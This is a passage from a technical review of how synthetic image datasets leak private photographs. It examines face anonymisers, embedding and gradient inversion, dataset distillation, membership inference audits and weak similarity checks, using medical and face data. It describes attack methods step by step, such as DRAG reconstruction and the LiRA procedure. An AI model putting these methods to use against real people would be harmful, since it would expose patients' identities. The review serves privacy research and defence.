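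The equation is correct, but an adversary does not need x_0 exactly, because an approximate face is enough for recognition. HYDRO also adds little noise. It stops at level 10 of 1,000, where the weight on the picture is about 0.995 and the weight on the noise about 0.1. At this noise level, the ceiling calculated earlier for image-to-image generation is about 650,000 bits for a 256 by 256 pixel colour picture, compared with 3,800 for Stable Diffusion at strength 0.5. Two inputs bypass the noise altogether. The denoising network receives the face embedding multiplied by −1, which holds the same information as the embedding itself, and the final blend uses the original photograph.

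The trained attack is a more direct test. The table shows the share of people whom recognition networks matched after the attack, at the same 0.1% threshold, for different amounts of noise. Lower FID means better image quality.

| Noise level | Denoising step | People matched after the attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 97% | 7.3 |
| 1 | No | 4% | 144 |
| 1 | Yes | 14% | 3.9 |
| 10 | Yes | 10% | 3.6 |
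| 20 | Yes | 8% | 4.1 |

A tiny amount of noise cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 4%, so the hidden traces of identity were fragile. Denoising then raised it to 14%. Processing a picture cannot by itself add information about its source, so either the attack network performs poorly on noisy pictures, and 4% understates how much identity information they contain, or the later steps bring identity back through the embedding or the blend. Neither explanation supports the claim that the noise had destroyed the identity.

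HYDRO's headline attack figure of 8% matches the results at level 20, while its headline image quality matches level 10. The difference is small, and HYDRO is still far harder to reverse than its rivals. A larger caveat is that the attack network had no diffusion prior, so a stronger attack may do better.

Some anonymisers are designed to be reversible, for instance so that police can later identify a witness. Labarbarie, Itier and Puech (2025), in *Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models*, run DDIM inversion on the compressed photograph to get its noise. They use a 128-bit secret key to generate a sequence of +1s and −1s, then multiply the noise covering the face by that sequence. Gaussian noise with some signs flipped is still Gaussian noise, so the sampler turns it into a realistic but different face. To reverse the anonymisation, the key holder inverts the anonymised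 picture, flips the same signs back and runs the sampler again.

At the 0.1% threshold on a standard set of face pairs, recognition networks accepted 91% to 99.6% of the original photographs, under 0.6% of the anonymised ones, and 39% to 71% of the restored ones. Restoration failed when the key was wrong by a single bit.

This experiment supports the earlier suggestion that a deterministic edit encodes the photograph, since someone with the key needed only the published picture to restore a face that was often recognisable. The key protects the witness here, but a hospital that regenerates a photograph from its own noise with a different prompt has no key and relies on a prompt that an adversary may guess.

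If a hospital used the same key for every photograph, anyone with a single original and its anonymised version could invert both, compare the signs and learn most of the list for the region the face covers. This follows from the method's arithmetic, not from a test. G2Face, an older anonymiser that Labarbarie and colleagues used for comparison, needs no key. It hides the original face inside the anonymised picture, and between 25% and 80% of its restored faces passed.

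### Rebuilding a photograph from its embedding

A hospital may store the embeddings it used for conditioning, or pass them to a contractor. Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, studied a similar exchange, in which a phone runs the first layers of an image encoder and sends the resulting features to a server that runs the rest. The server wants the photograph. It has the encoder's weights, which are public for CLIP and DINOv2, and uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 as its prior. The attack works as follows:

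1. It starts from random noise in Stable Diffusion's compressed space.
2. At each noise level, it predicts the clean image from the current noisy one and decodes it to pixels.
3. It runs the encoder on that prediction and measures how far the features are from the ones it received.
4. It moves the noisy image in the direction that shrinks the distance, then adds a little noise back and repeats the level several times before going on to the next.

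The encoder has discarded more information at deeper layers. The table gives the visible difference (LPIPS) between the reconstruction and the original for a 12-layer version of CLIP. The last column gives results for a model trained only on bedrooms instead of Stable Diffusion.

| Features taken after layer | Best older attack | DRAG | DRAG with a bedroom prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
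| 6 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.157 |
| 9 | 0.214 | 0.097 | 0.394 |
| 12 | 0.579 | 0.186 | 0.494 |

The choice of prior hardly matters at layer 3, because the features hold nearly the whole photograph, but it matters a great deal at layer 12. Much of what makes the layer 12 reconstructions look right comes from patterns Stable Diffusion learned from ordinary pictures, which fill gaps in the features with good guesses. The layer 12 features still reveal some of the private photograph, since even the bedroom model outperformed the older attacks at that layer.

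Lei and colleagues tested only ten images from each of three collections, so the figures are rough. More importantly, their server received as many numbers as the picture has pixel values. The encoder cuts a 224 by 224 pixel picture into 196 patches and describes each with 768 numbers, for a total of 150,528. Many conditioning systems instead use one summary vector for the whole photograph, which is around 200 times smaller, and the results do not carry over to them. The unCLIP decoder described earlier is a better guide to those systems, and its pictures differ from the photograph in their details. A hospital that keeps features for every patch should treat them as it treats the photographs.

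The study also shows why a defence needs testing against an adversary who knows about it. Removing half of the feature channels made DRAG's reconstructions useless, with an LPIPS of 0.745. But when the researchers changed the attack to ignore channels with unusually small values, which were mostly the removed ones, the LPIPS fell to 0.378. Shuffling the patches hurt the attack more. A small network guessed a patch's original position correctly only 21% of the time, but its guesses were usually close, and some reconstructions kept recognisable features of the photograph.

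An adversary who has only the published pictures could compute their embeddings and attack those, but would mainly recover the published pictures, as with inversion.

### Working back from a distilled dataset

Dataset distillation shrinks a large training set to a small synthetic one that trains a classifier almost as well. Recent algorithms do this by trajectory matching, which adjusts the synthetic images until a network trained on them passes through nearly the same sequence of weights as a network trained on the real data. Many distilled images look like coloured noise, which encouraged the belief that they protect privacy.

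In *Turning Black Box into White Box*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite, because a synthetic set that reproduces a model's weights also reveals whatever those weights reveal. Their three-stage Information Revelation Attack starts from the released synthetic set and some similar public images.

The adversary first works out how the owner made the set. Training loss falls at different rates on sets made by different algorithms, so the adversary distils many sets from public images, records how the loss falls on each, and trains a classifier to identify the algorithm and network design from that record. With five algorithms and four network designs to choose from, the classifier was right about 80% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 5% for random guessing.

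Next, the adversary trains a network of the inferred design on the released set, producing a close copy of the owner's private model. The adversary then runs a membership test on a suspected image, using the copy's response at each layer. The attack reportedly identified up to 77.6% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In one comparison, the share identified fell from 53.1% to 3.3% when the test used only the copy's final output.

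The paper's description of its data casts doubt on these figures. It says the researchers distilled 80% of the training images and used the other 20% as the member samples. If so, the "members" were never distilled and could not have leaked through the distillation. If the non-members came from the separate public collection, as seems likely, the test may also only distinguish between two collections, a flaw Liang and You found in earlier studies.

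In the last stage, the adversary tries to rebuild training images with a pair of diffusion networks trained on the public images. Two extra penalties are added to the training. One penalizes generated images that the copied model doesn't assign to the intended class, and the other penalizes images that don't affect the copied model's training the way the released set did. By the paper's measure, the attack recovered 94% of its targets.

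Without the two penalties, the diffusion networks draw only on the public images, which gives a prior-only baseline of 47%. Adding the penalties reduced the average distance to the nearest real image, measured in a classifier's features, from 1,048 to 489. The adversary therefore learned a good deal from the released set that was not available from public images. But a picture counts as recovered if a classifier trained on the real data assigns it to the intended class, so any convincing picture of a frog passes. The distance is a better measure, but it needs a comparison with real frogs outside the private set. If the generated frogs are just as close to those, the attack has recovered what frogs look like in general and nothing about any particular photograph.

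The attack's first stage, training a local copy, would work just as well with an image-conditioned set, because anyone can train a classifier on published pictures. Inferring the algorithm would be less useful there, since the hospital has not matched any trajectory. SelMatch, one of the five distillation algorithms, starts from a selection of source images and updates only some of them, so parts of its released set may stay very close to the originals.

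### Gradients shared in joint training

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one generator without pooling their photographs. Each hospital computes a gradient on its own images and sends only the gradient to a central server, which combines the gradients and updates the model. The server has access to each hospital's gradient, and so might anyone who intercepts it, but recipients of the finished synthetic images do not.

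Huang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models*, examine a server that follows the rules but is curious. It knows the model, the noise ε and the noise level t behind each gradient g. It then looks for the image x̂ whose gradient is closest to g:

min over x̂ of ‖ ∇_θ ‖ε − ε_θ(√ā_t · x̂ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε, t)‖² − g ‖

Searching directly over the pixels of a 128 by 128 picture produced only a blur in roughly the right colours. The GIDM attack splits the search into two phases. In the generative phase, it adjusts the trained diffusion model's starting noise until the generated picture has nearly the right gradient. The model can generate only realistic pictures, which greatly narrows the search. In the fine-tuning phase, GIDM starts from that picture and adjusts its pixels directly. The table gives the LPIPS difference from the original photograph.

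| Method | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Search over pixels alone | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Generative phase alone | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Both phases | 0.04 | 0.003 |

The generative phase produced a clean, convincing, but inaccurate portrait. The colours and pose were right, and many studies would count its LPIPS distance as a success, but the hair, background and face differed from the photograph. Running the phase for up to 15,000 steps did not remove these differences. The pixel adjustments did, because they were not limited to images the model tends to generate and could follow the gradient to the actual person.

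The server's prior was the jointly trained model, which had probably been trained on the target photographs. Some of the generative phase's success may therefore have come from the model's weights, and a test using a prior trained on other images would have shown how much.

GIDM also depends on the server knowing the noise. When the hospitals draw the noise ε and the noise level t privately, the server has to estimate both along with the image. GIDM+, a second version of the attack, managed this for 32 by 32 pixel pictures, with an LPIPS of 0.14 against 0.32 for the better of two older attacks, but Huang and colleagues found larger pictures difficult. The attack could work without being given t, which is a single number from 1 to 1,000, but ε has as many unknown values as the picture. Letting each hospital draw its own noise has no downside and makes the attack much harder, but it doesn't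 guarantee privacy.

Gradients from other kinds of model also leak private images. In *Is Diffusion Model Safe?*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024) start with a public diffusion model and an unrelated public picture. They fine-tune the diffusion model until its output produces the same gradient in the attacked model as the private image did. Each private image requires a separate fine-tuning run. They recovered pictures of up to 512 by 512 pixels, compared with 128 by 128 for earlier attacks. They also report that the starting picture did not affect the result. This suggests that the attack recovers the private image, since an invented picture would tend to vary with the starting picture.

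Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models for Private Image Reconstruction*, leave the diffusion model unchanged and use the leaked gradient to steer its sampling from random noise. They report that this still reconstructs private images when the gradients carry a small amount of differential privacy noise, because diffusion models are good at removing noise.

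## What membership tests find in synthetic datasets and the models trained on them

Reconstruction attacks are laborious, and researchers have rarely used them on whole synthetic datasets. Most evidence of whether these datasets leak private information comes from membership inference, usually against a classifier trained on the synthetic images. Two groups report that training on synthetic images improves privacy, but a stricter test of one of their methods found substantial leakage, and a benchmark on faces, skin lesions and X-rays gave mixed results.

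### Two reports of better privacy

Yuan and colleagues tested the method described earlier, in which a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion starts each generation from a noised private image. They split ImageNette, ten easy ImageNet classes, in half. They fine-tuned the generator on one half, generated an equal number of synthetic images and trained a classifier on them. An adversary who could query the classifier then tried to tell which photographs came from the fine-tuning half.

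The adversary used the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which has four steps:

1. Train many shadow models, half with the suspected photograph in their private data and half without it.
2. Record the probability p that each shadow model gives to the photograph's label, and convert it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models that had the photograph, with mean μ_in and variance σ_in², and another to the models that did not, with mean μ_out and variance σ_out².
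4. Measure φ on the classifier under attack and compute the ratio of the two curves' heights at that point.

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

A large Λ means that the classifier behaves like the models trained with the photograph. The adversary labels every photograph whose Λ exceeds a threshold as a member, and the threshold determines the false positive rate. When the classifier is trained only on synthetic images, the adversary has to repeat the whole pipeline for each shadow model, because the photograph can affect the classifier only through the generator. Yuan and colleagues did this with 16 fine-tuned generators and 16 classifiers.

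LiRA reportedly identified 0.001% of members at an FPR of 0.1% when the classifier was trained on synthetic images, and 0.01% when it was trained on real ones. Both figures are below the 0.1% that random guessing would achieve, so the units are probably wrong. If the figures are fractions rather than percentages, the attack identified 0.1% of members with synthetic data, which is no better than guessing, and 1% with real data.

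Even on that reading, the evidence is weak. The test used ordinary, correctly labelled images, and the classifier trained on real images leaked so little that there was not much leakage for synthetic data to reduce. It is also unclear from the paper whether the generator started from noised private photographs in this test, as it does in the full method. Yuan and colleagues also searched for copies with SSCD, a network trained to detect duplicated images, and saw no obvious copying in the matches they displayed.

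Resmini and colleagues make a similar claim for their caption-based pipeline, in which a classifier trained on the real images labels the synthetic ones. They ran LiRA with 256 shadow models on ten datasets. The attack's AUC, where 50 is random guessing, averaged 66.8 for classifiers trained on real images and 61.3 for those trained on synthetic images, with almost no change in average accuracy. The drop in AUC ranged from 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 to 8.1 on photographs of cats and dogs.

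AUC is an average score, so it has the weakness described at the start. The shadow models, as Resmini and colleagues describe them, are also a problem because they were trained directly on real images, without the captioning, generation and relabelling. LiRA's two bell curves would then describe classifiers trained with and without the photograph itself, whereas the classifier under attack had at most seen something derived from it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from an attack that did not fit its target.

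Their most useful finding for a hospital is that leakage grew as they made more images from the same captions. On photographs of cars, the AUC rose from 55.0 with one synthetic image for every ten real ones to 79.4 with 20 synthetic images for every real one, close to the 82.5 for the classifier trained on real photographs. Part of the rise is unavoidable, because accuracy also rose, from 30% to 88%, and a classifier with very low accuracy has little to leak. Still, their combined score for accuracy and privacy was best on eight of the ten datasets when the synthetic set was no larger than the real one.

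### An audit with planted canaries

Zhao and Zhang test Yuan and colleagues' pipeline more stringently in the CIFAR-10 audit introduced at the start. They mislabel their 500 canaries to make memorisation easy to detect. A classifier that has never seen a particular cat labelled "dog" will call it a cat, but training on the mislabelled picture usually raises its confidence in "dog", and LiRA can measure the difference. The other 49,500 images stay in every model's private data, so only the canaries vary.

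The table compares the diffusion pipeline with other ways of training a classifier. The last column gives computing time as a multiple of ordinary training.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Canaries identified at 0.1% FPR | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, no protection | 94.78% | 100% | 1 |
| 20,000 selected real images | 92.57% | 72.94% | 2.9 |
| Student taught by a private classifier | 92.09% | 43.38% | 2.9 |
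| Image-to-image diffusion | 82.64% | 12.65% | 385 |
| Distilled images, public starting images | 80.42% | 0.18% | 40 |
| DP-SGD, tuned for medium accuracy | 83.26% | 0.40% | 0.4 |
| DP-SGD, tuned for high accuracy | 90.36% | 9.31% | 1.9 |

Replacing the real images with diffusion images cut the share of canaries identified from 100% to 12.65%. DP-SGD reached about the same accuracy as the diffusion pipeline while exposing only 0.40% of the canaries, and it took roughly a thousandth of the computing time. The high-accuracy version of DP-SGD also leaked less than the diffusion pipeline and was almost eight points more accurate.

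The DP-SGD rows come with no useful privacy guarantee, though. Their privacy budgets are about 44 million and 180 million, and even a budget of 10 allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of 22,000. The training added very little noise, so any protection probably came from clipping each image's influence and from training for only 4 or 16 passes over the data, compared with 200 for the unprotected classifier. The table therefore shows only how the methods fared against one attack, and a better attack could change their order.

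The diffusion figure is also less certain than the others. The pipeline was so slow that Zhao and Zhang halved the number of shadow models to 16 and cut the generator's sampling to 10 steps, compared with the 30 that Yuan and colleagues used. If each of the 16 models took a turn as the target, the test had 4,000 scores from non-members, and a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to only four false positives.

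Part of the 12.65% probably comes from the wrong labels, which image-to-image generation keeps and text-only generation does not. Most patients' photographs are labeled correctly, so this attack would probably identify fewer of them. But the attack could only query the classifier, while an adversary with the synthetic images could look directly for near-copies of a photograph.

### What a 12.65% detection rate means for one person

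The practical effect of a detection rate depends on how many of the adversary's candidates are members. Suppose an insurer wants to know which of its 10,000 skin photographs are in a hospital's private dataset, and the attack works as well on those photographs as it did on the canaries.

If half the photographs are members, the attack correctly accuses about 630 of them and wrongly accuses about 5 of the others, so 99% of its accusations are right. If only 1% are members, it correctly accuses about 13 of the 100 members and wrongly accuses about 10 of the other 9,900, so 56% are right. The general formula for this share, called precision, is

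precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where π is the share of candidates who are members.

An accusation that is right 56% of the time is still informative, because each person on the insurer's list had only a 1% chance of being in the dataset before the attack. If the dataset contains only melanoma patients, an accusation raises the estimated chance that a customer has had melanoma from 1% to more than half. The attack also puts ten people who were never in the dataset under the same suspicion. At the 0.40% rate of the medium DP-SGD classifier, precision would be 80% if half the candidates were members and only 4% if 1% were.

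### Copies that a membership test misses

Zhao and Zhang found a more pronounced version of the source-image problem in dataset distillation. The algorithms they tested start with a set of 10,000 images and adjust the pixels until the set trains a network much as the 50,000 private images would. The starting images can be private photographs, similar pictures from a public collection, or random noise.

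One algorithm, distribution matching, adjusts the synthetic images until networks with random weights summarise them the same way as the private images. When the synthetic images started as private images, the attack identified 18.02% of canaries. Starting from public images reduced this to 0.18%, but accuracy fell from 84.33% to 75.00%.

The attack identified 18% of the canaries on average, but it found 88.89% of those that served as starting images and 0.16% of those that did not. About one canary in five was a starting image. Distillation protected the other canaries almost perfectly, because a few hundred mislabelled pictures barely alter the averages that the algorithm matches. The source images in an image-conditioned dataset are in the same position as the starting images, so an auditor should report their leakage separately from that of photographs used only in training.

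How a developer chooses those images also matters. In the second row of the table above, the classifier trained on 20,000 real images that an algorithm had picked because models tend to forget them during training. Such images are informative but also unusual. The algorithm picked 74% of the mislabelled canaries, while random choice would pick about 40%. Some ordinary images that were safe in the full dataset became much easier to identify in the smaller one. A hospital that picks its most distinctive lesions as source images, to add variety, may therefore concentrate the risk on the patients who are easiest to recognise.

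MTT and DATM, two algorithms that use trajectory matching, appeared far safer. Even when they started from private images, the attack identified only 1.51% and 1.29% of canaries. But Zhao and Zhang compared the synthetic images with the private ones side by side and found obvious copying.

The score is low because both algorithms match only the early and middle parts of training, before a network has memorised any mislabelled pictures. The classifier memorises the slightly altered synthetic picture, but its output on the original is much like any other classifier's. LiRA therefore detects little unusual behaviour on the original, although anyone who opens the released file can see the private picture.

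In the third row of the table, a student classifier learned from synthetic images that a private classifier, the teacher, had labelled with its full set of confidences. One of these images scored only 0.17 for similarity to a private picture, where 1 means identical, yet the teacher gave the two almost the same confidences. The student assigned the wrong label to only 5% of the canaries, compared with 100% for the teacher, but the small traces of the wrong labels were enough for LiRA to identify 43.38% of the canaries.

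This applies directly to Resmini and colleagues' pipeline, which also trains a new classifier on a private classifier's confidences. Measuring how much private information those labels leak requires a separate test, with shadow models that include the relabelling step.

### A benchmark on faces, skin lesions and X-rays

Chung and colleagues worked with datasets closer in size to a hospital's. They used 2,000 celebrity photographs from CelebA (eight each of 250 people), 924 images of three skin cancers from Fitzpatrick17k, and 2,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert. They compared nine ways of making synthetic images, most of them with three synthetic images for each real one, and ran three attacks:

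1. The first attack uses the synthetic images. It computes an embedding of the suspected photograph, finds the most similar synthetic images and feeds the average similarity to a small network that predicts membership.
2. The second attack uses a classifier trained on the synthetic images. It checks whether the classifier's loss on the suspected photograph is unusually low.
3. The third attack is a variant of LiRA that uses 100 deliberately mislabelled images.

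The table shows the share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate when the generator was Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 128 and prompted with text. The last column is for a classifier trained on the real images without protection.

| Dataset | From the synthetic images | From a classifier trained on them | From a classifier trained on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 8.3% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
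| Fitzpatrick17k skin cancers | 7.8% | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| CheXpert X-rays | 15.3% | 40.6% | 76.6% |

The synthetic images leaked more than the classifier on faces and skin cancers, but less on X-rays. Chung and colleagues attribute this to how much the images in each dataset vary. Faces differ in many visible ways, so a synthetic face that resembles one training photograph is easy to link to it, whereas chest X-rays look so similar that a resemblance reveals little about which patient was in the training set. The researchers conclude that whether the images or the classifier are safer to release depends on the dataset, and that sharing images may be preferable when they all look alike.

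But anyone who receives the synthetic X-rays can also train a classifier on them, so a hospital that publishes them should assume that an adversary can identify at least 40.6% of members at this FPR.

For X-rays, increasing the generator's capacity from LoRA rank 16 to 256 raised the share of members identified using the images from 4.0% to 24.0%, while the diagnostic classifier's AUC improved only from 0.677 to 0.690.

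Almost all the methods in the benchmark use text or labels, but one starts from real images. Chung and colleagues trained a diffusion model from scratch on the private photographs and ran it in image-to-image mode at several strengths. The CelebA results are the most direct measurement here of how strength affects leakage from the released images.

| Strength | Members identified from the images at 1% FPR | Classifier's F1 score |
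|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25.2% | 0.843 |
| 0.7 | 20.5% | 0.840 |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 0.842 |
| 0.9 | 11.9% | 0.824 |
| 1.0 | 8.9% | 0.800 |

The F1 score measures how well a classifier trained on the images recognises facial attributes such as smiling. Raising the strength from 0.6 to 0.8 cut leakage by a third and barely lowered the F1 score. At full strength, generation starts from nearly pure noise, so the remaining 8.9% leakage probably comes mainly from the model's weights.

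The trend is only suggestive, because Chung and colleagues repeated the experiment on two halves of the data and the results differed between them by 5 to 13 percentage points. The decline was smaller and uneven on skin cancers. On X-rays, the attack stayed near 3% at every strength, which is consistent with similarity revealing little about X-rays.

### Did synthetic data beat DP-SGD?

Chung and colleagues found that some classifiers trained on synthetic images balanced accuracy and privacy better than classifiers trained on real images with DP-SGD. On skin cancers, a classifier trained on LoRA images was 74.0% accurate and exposed 4.4% of members. With DP-SGD, accuracy was 72.0% and exposure 4.1% at a privacy budget of 7,000, and 67.1% and 2.4% at a budget of 100.

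Differences this small mean little with so few images. With 924 images divided between members and non-members, an FPR of 1% allows at most about five non-members to be wrongly flagged as members. The strictest DP-SGD setting, a budget of 10, exposed 5.6% of members, the same share as training with no protection. More noise should reduce leakage, so chance must account for much of the variation.

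On X-rays, synthetic data was more useful than DP-SGD but less private. With a budget of 1,000, DP-SGD gave a diagnostic AUC of 0.605 and exposed 6.0% of members, while LoRA images gave 0.683 and exposed 40.6%. Images from SMP-LoRA, a version of LoRA designed to resist membership attacks, exposed at least 69% of members.

The strongest result for synthetic data was its accuracy for patients with darker skin. Averaged over several privacy budgets, DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 6.9 points for a lighter skin type and 9.0 points for the darkest one. The synthetic methods lowered it by an average of 4.9 and 2.1 points, respectively.

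LoRA and Textual Inversion also did better than the DP-SGD baseline against the third attack. Chung and colleagues suggest that making three synthetic images from each real one dilutes the generator's memory of any single photograph. But Resmini and colleagues found that leakage grew as they made more images from each caption.

The attack compares shadow models trained on an image with the right label to models trained on it with the wrong label, whereas ordinary LiRA compares models trained with and without the image. It therefore tests whether a classifier has memorized a label, and it could miss a photograph that the generator had copied faithfully.

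### Why the two studies disagree

Zhao and Zhang conclude that none of the methods they tested offers a better trade-off than DP-SGD. Chung and colleagues conclude that some synthetic data does, but the two studies' experiments differ in almost every important respect.

| | Zhao and Zhang | Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Private images | 50,000 | 924 to 2,000 |
| Main input steering Stable Diffusion | Noised private image and text | Captions or disease names |
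| Synthetic images per real image | 1 | 3 |
| Images tested | Mislabelled canaries | Mostly ordinary images |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| DP-SGD budget | 44 million and 180 million | 10 to 7,000 |

Conditioning explains part of the gap. Chung and colleagues' best synthetic classifiers came from text-conditioned generators, and Zhao and Zhang also found little leakage from text prompts. The X-ray classifiers are the exception. Their generators were also conditioned on text, but they were fine-tuned on very few images and leaked heavily, probably through their weights.

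The DP-SGD privacy budgets explain much of the rest. At a budget of 44 million, the noise is negligible, so DP-SGD looks accurate, and an attack on 50,000 images finds little to exploit. At budgets of 10 to 100, the noise is large enough to matter, and with only a thousand or two training images it greatly reduces accuracy. Zhao and Zhang's comparison therefore makes DP-SGD look more accurate than it would be with a stronger guarantee, while Chung and colleagues show how much accuracy is lost with such a guarantee on a small dataset.

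The detection rates are not directly comparable either. The 40.6% that Chung and colleagues measured on X-rays suggests a worse leak than Zhao and Zhang's 12.65%, but it came with ten times the false positive rate. If 1% of the candidates were members, only 29% of the X-rays flagged as members would be correct, compared with 56% of the images flagged in the CIFAR-10 test. The canaries bias the comparison the other way, making the CIFAR-10 attack look stronger, because they represent the worst case and most of the X-rays do not.

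A new experiment should first separate the two routes by which a photograph can leak. With the dataset, classifier and attack held fixed, that takes four versions of the synthetic data:

| | Class name as the only prompt | Private photograph steers each image |
|---|---|---|
| Public generator, no fine-tuning | Control: nothing private enters | Conditioning leakage alone |
| Generator fine-tuned on the photographs | Weight leakage alone | Both routes |

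Zhao and Zhang's comparison covers only the bottom row, and neither study attacked the top-right case, a public generator that never trained on the private data. That case matters most to a hospital that wants to avoid fine-tuning. The same grid could then be run at several strengths and with one, three and twenty synthetic images per photograph.

Besides mislabelled images, the canaries should include correctly labelled photographs with something unusual in them, such as a tattoo or a rare lesion. If image-to-image generation exposed the mislabelled images but not the unusual ones, the wrong labels would be the main cause of the leakage that Zhao and Zhang measured. The experiment should attack both the released images and the classifier, and state a meaningful DP-SGD budget for any comparison. It needs 10,000 non-member scores for an FPR of 0.1% to correspond to ten false positives.

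Members and non-members must also come from the same source, as Liang and You pointed out. *Synthetic and (Un)Secure*, by Coscia, Ferrari and colleagues, shows the problem with using different sources. They trained a network to tell real vehicle photographs in COCO, a public collection, from pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the same captions. They then used it to recognise photographs from Stable Diffusion's training set. At an FPR of 0.2%, it identified 2% or 6% of them, depending on how closely their captions matched COCO's.

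When they trained the network directly on examples from the two collections, without any generated pictures, it was 92.7% accurate because it had learned to tell the collections apart. Yuan, Zhao, Chung and their colleagues all avoided this problem by splitting single datasets.

### Why distance to the nearest real image is a poor measure

Many companies use a simpler check than any of these attacks. They measure how close each synthetic record lies to its nearest real one and approve the release if few are too close. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, reviewed twelve companies that sell synthetic data products. Five offered no differential privacy and relied on similarity checks of this kind. There are three common tests, each of which uses a set of real records held back from training as a benchmark:

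1. Identical match share counts exact copies of training records. The synthetic data passes if it contains no more of them than the held-back data does.
2. Distance to closest record compares the distances from the training records to their nearest neighbours in the synthetic data and in the held-back data. The synthetic data passes if its 5th percentile is at least as large.
3. Nearest neighbour distance ratio divides the distance to the nearest record by the distance to the second nearest, then compares the 5th percentiles in the same way.

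The 5th percentile stays the same however close the closest few per cent of records are, and those records may belong to the people most at risk. In the skin-lesion set, the 92 dermatofibromas make up 1.1% of the 8,012 photographs. A hospital could publish all 92 with one pixel changed in each, and the set could still pass all three tests, provided that the other synthetic images were far enough from the real ones. Ganev and De Cristofaro give a similar counterexample, in which synthetic data that reproduces every outlier in the training data still passes.

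Removing synthetic records that lie too close to real ones can reveal where the real ones are. In a two-dimensional example, Ganev and De Cristofaro found that such a filter left visible holes in the synthetic data. Each hole surrounds a real record, so an adversary who can generate enough data can locate the real records.

The test scores can also leak information about the training data. Because the tests add no randomness, an adversary who can run them twice, with and without a particular person, can tell from the change whether that person was in the training data. An attack based on this succeeded every time. A second attack used the scores and access to the generator to reconstruct between 78% and 100% of the outliers in five datasets, including one of handwritten digits. Training the generator with differential privacy did not prevent this, because the scores were still computed from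 the real data without any noise.

Four of the five datasets held rows of numbers or categories rather than images, and these two attacks would not work against a hospital that publishes one fixed set of images and keeps its scores private. The tests themselves are still weak. A synthetic image that is very close to a patient's photograph, and much closer to it than to comparable photographs, is good evidence of a leak, but a large distance is poor evidence of safety.

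Chung and colleagues' X-ray results show the same failure on medical images. Their first attack, much like the companies' tests, relies on similarity to the nearest synthetic images. It identified 3.2% of members at an FPR of 1% when the X-rays came from a variational autoencoder, an older type of generator. A hospital that checked only similarity would therefore have found little to worry about, but a classifier trained on those same X-rays exposed 60.6% of members.

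## Synthetic face datasets: leakage of identity through conditioning

Faces give a clearer test of conditioning leakage than X-rays or skin lesions, because researchers can use face-recognition networks to check whether two pictures show the same person. Developers have also published large synthetic face datasets and the methods used to make them, and some of those methods start from photographs of real people.

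### Why researchers turned to synthetic faces

A face-recognition network, or recogniser, learns from many photographs of each of many people. Researchers used to collect these from the web without asking the people in them. CASIA-WebFace, a standard training set, contains 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people, taken from the film database IMDb. The GDPR and an Illinois law on biometric data now protect facial images, and many distributors have withdrawn their collections. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros et al., 2025), a review later published in npj Artificial Intelligence, lists 16 real datasets. Ten are no longer available from their original distributors, and three others were never public.

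Synthetic faces train recognisers almost as well as real ones. Recognisers trained on about 500,000 images from VariFace, the best synthetic set in the review, averaged 94.1% accuracy on five standard tests, compared with 94.7% for those trained on a similar number of real images from CASIA-WebFace. Training on six million VariFace images raised the average to 95.7%.

Most generators still learn from real faces. Many use CASIA-WebFace itself. Others use FFHQ, 70,000 Flickr photographs with permissive licences, which the review considers more ethical. But the owner of a photograph grants its licence, and the owner may not be the person in it.

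### How a generator sets an identity

A synthetic training set typically contains about 50 pictures of each of 10,000 invented people. Each person's face must stay the same while pose and lighting vary, so most generators take one input that sets the identity, often an embedding from a recogniser trained on real people, and another that sets the style. Recognisers compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for most pairs of strangers.

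*DCFace* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model trained on FFHQ to generate the face of an invented person. A second diffusion model combines this face with a style photograph, which is a real picture of somebody else from CASIA-WebFace. To keep the real person's identity out, the system divides the photograph's features into a 5 by 5 grid and passes on only each cell's mean and spread. With a 7 by 7 grid, the share of pictures that stayed close to the average for their invented person fell from 90% to 59%. The researchers suggest that a finer grid lets through details related to identity, so a style input can also leak who someone is.

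Sun, Patras and colleagues (2024), in *CemiFace*, use random noise instead of a style photograph to vary the pictures. Their generator receives the embedding of a source image and a number m, from −1 to 1, that sets how similar the new face should be to the source. During training, the loss includes the penalty

(1 − t/T) · |1 − s| + (t/T) · |m − s|

where s is the similarity between the source and the predicted clean face, t is the noise level and T is the highest level. Faces generated at m = 0 trained the best recognisers, and Sun and colleagues describe them as looking extremely different from their sources. The sources were photographs of real people, one each, from WebFace4M, a collection of about four million celebrity photographs.

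### Searching for real people in six datasets

In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) compared every image in six synthetic datasets with every photograph in a dataset used to train its generator, which meant about 250 billion pairs for DCFace. A face recognition model scored each pair for similarity, and they examined the 1,500 most similar pairs from each synthetic dataset by eye. They found leaked faces in all six, and published only examples on which several observers all agreed. Some synthetic faces were slightly altered training photographs, while others showed someone from the training set in a new pose or light.

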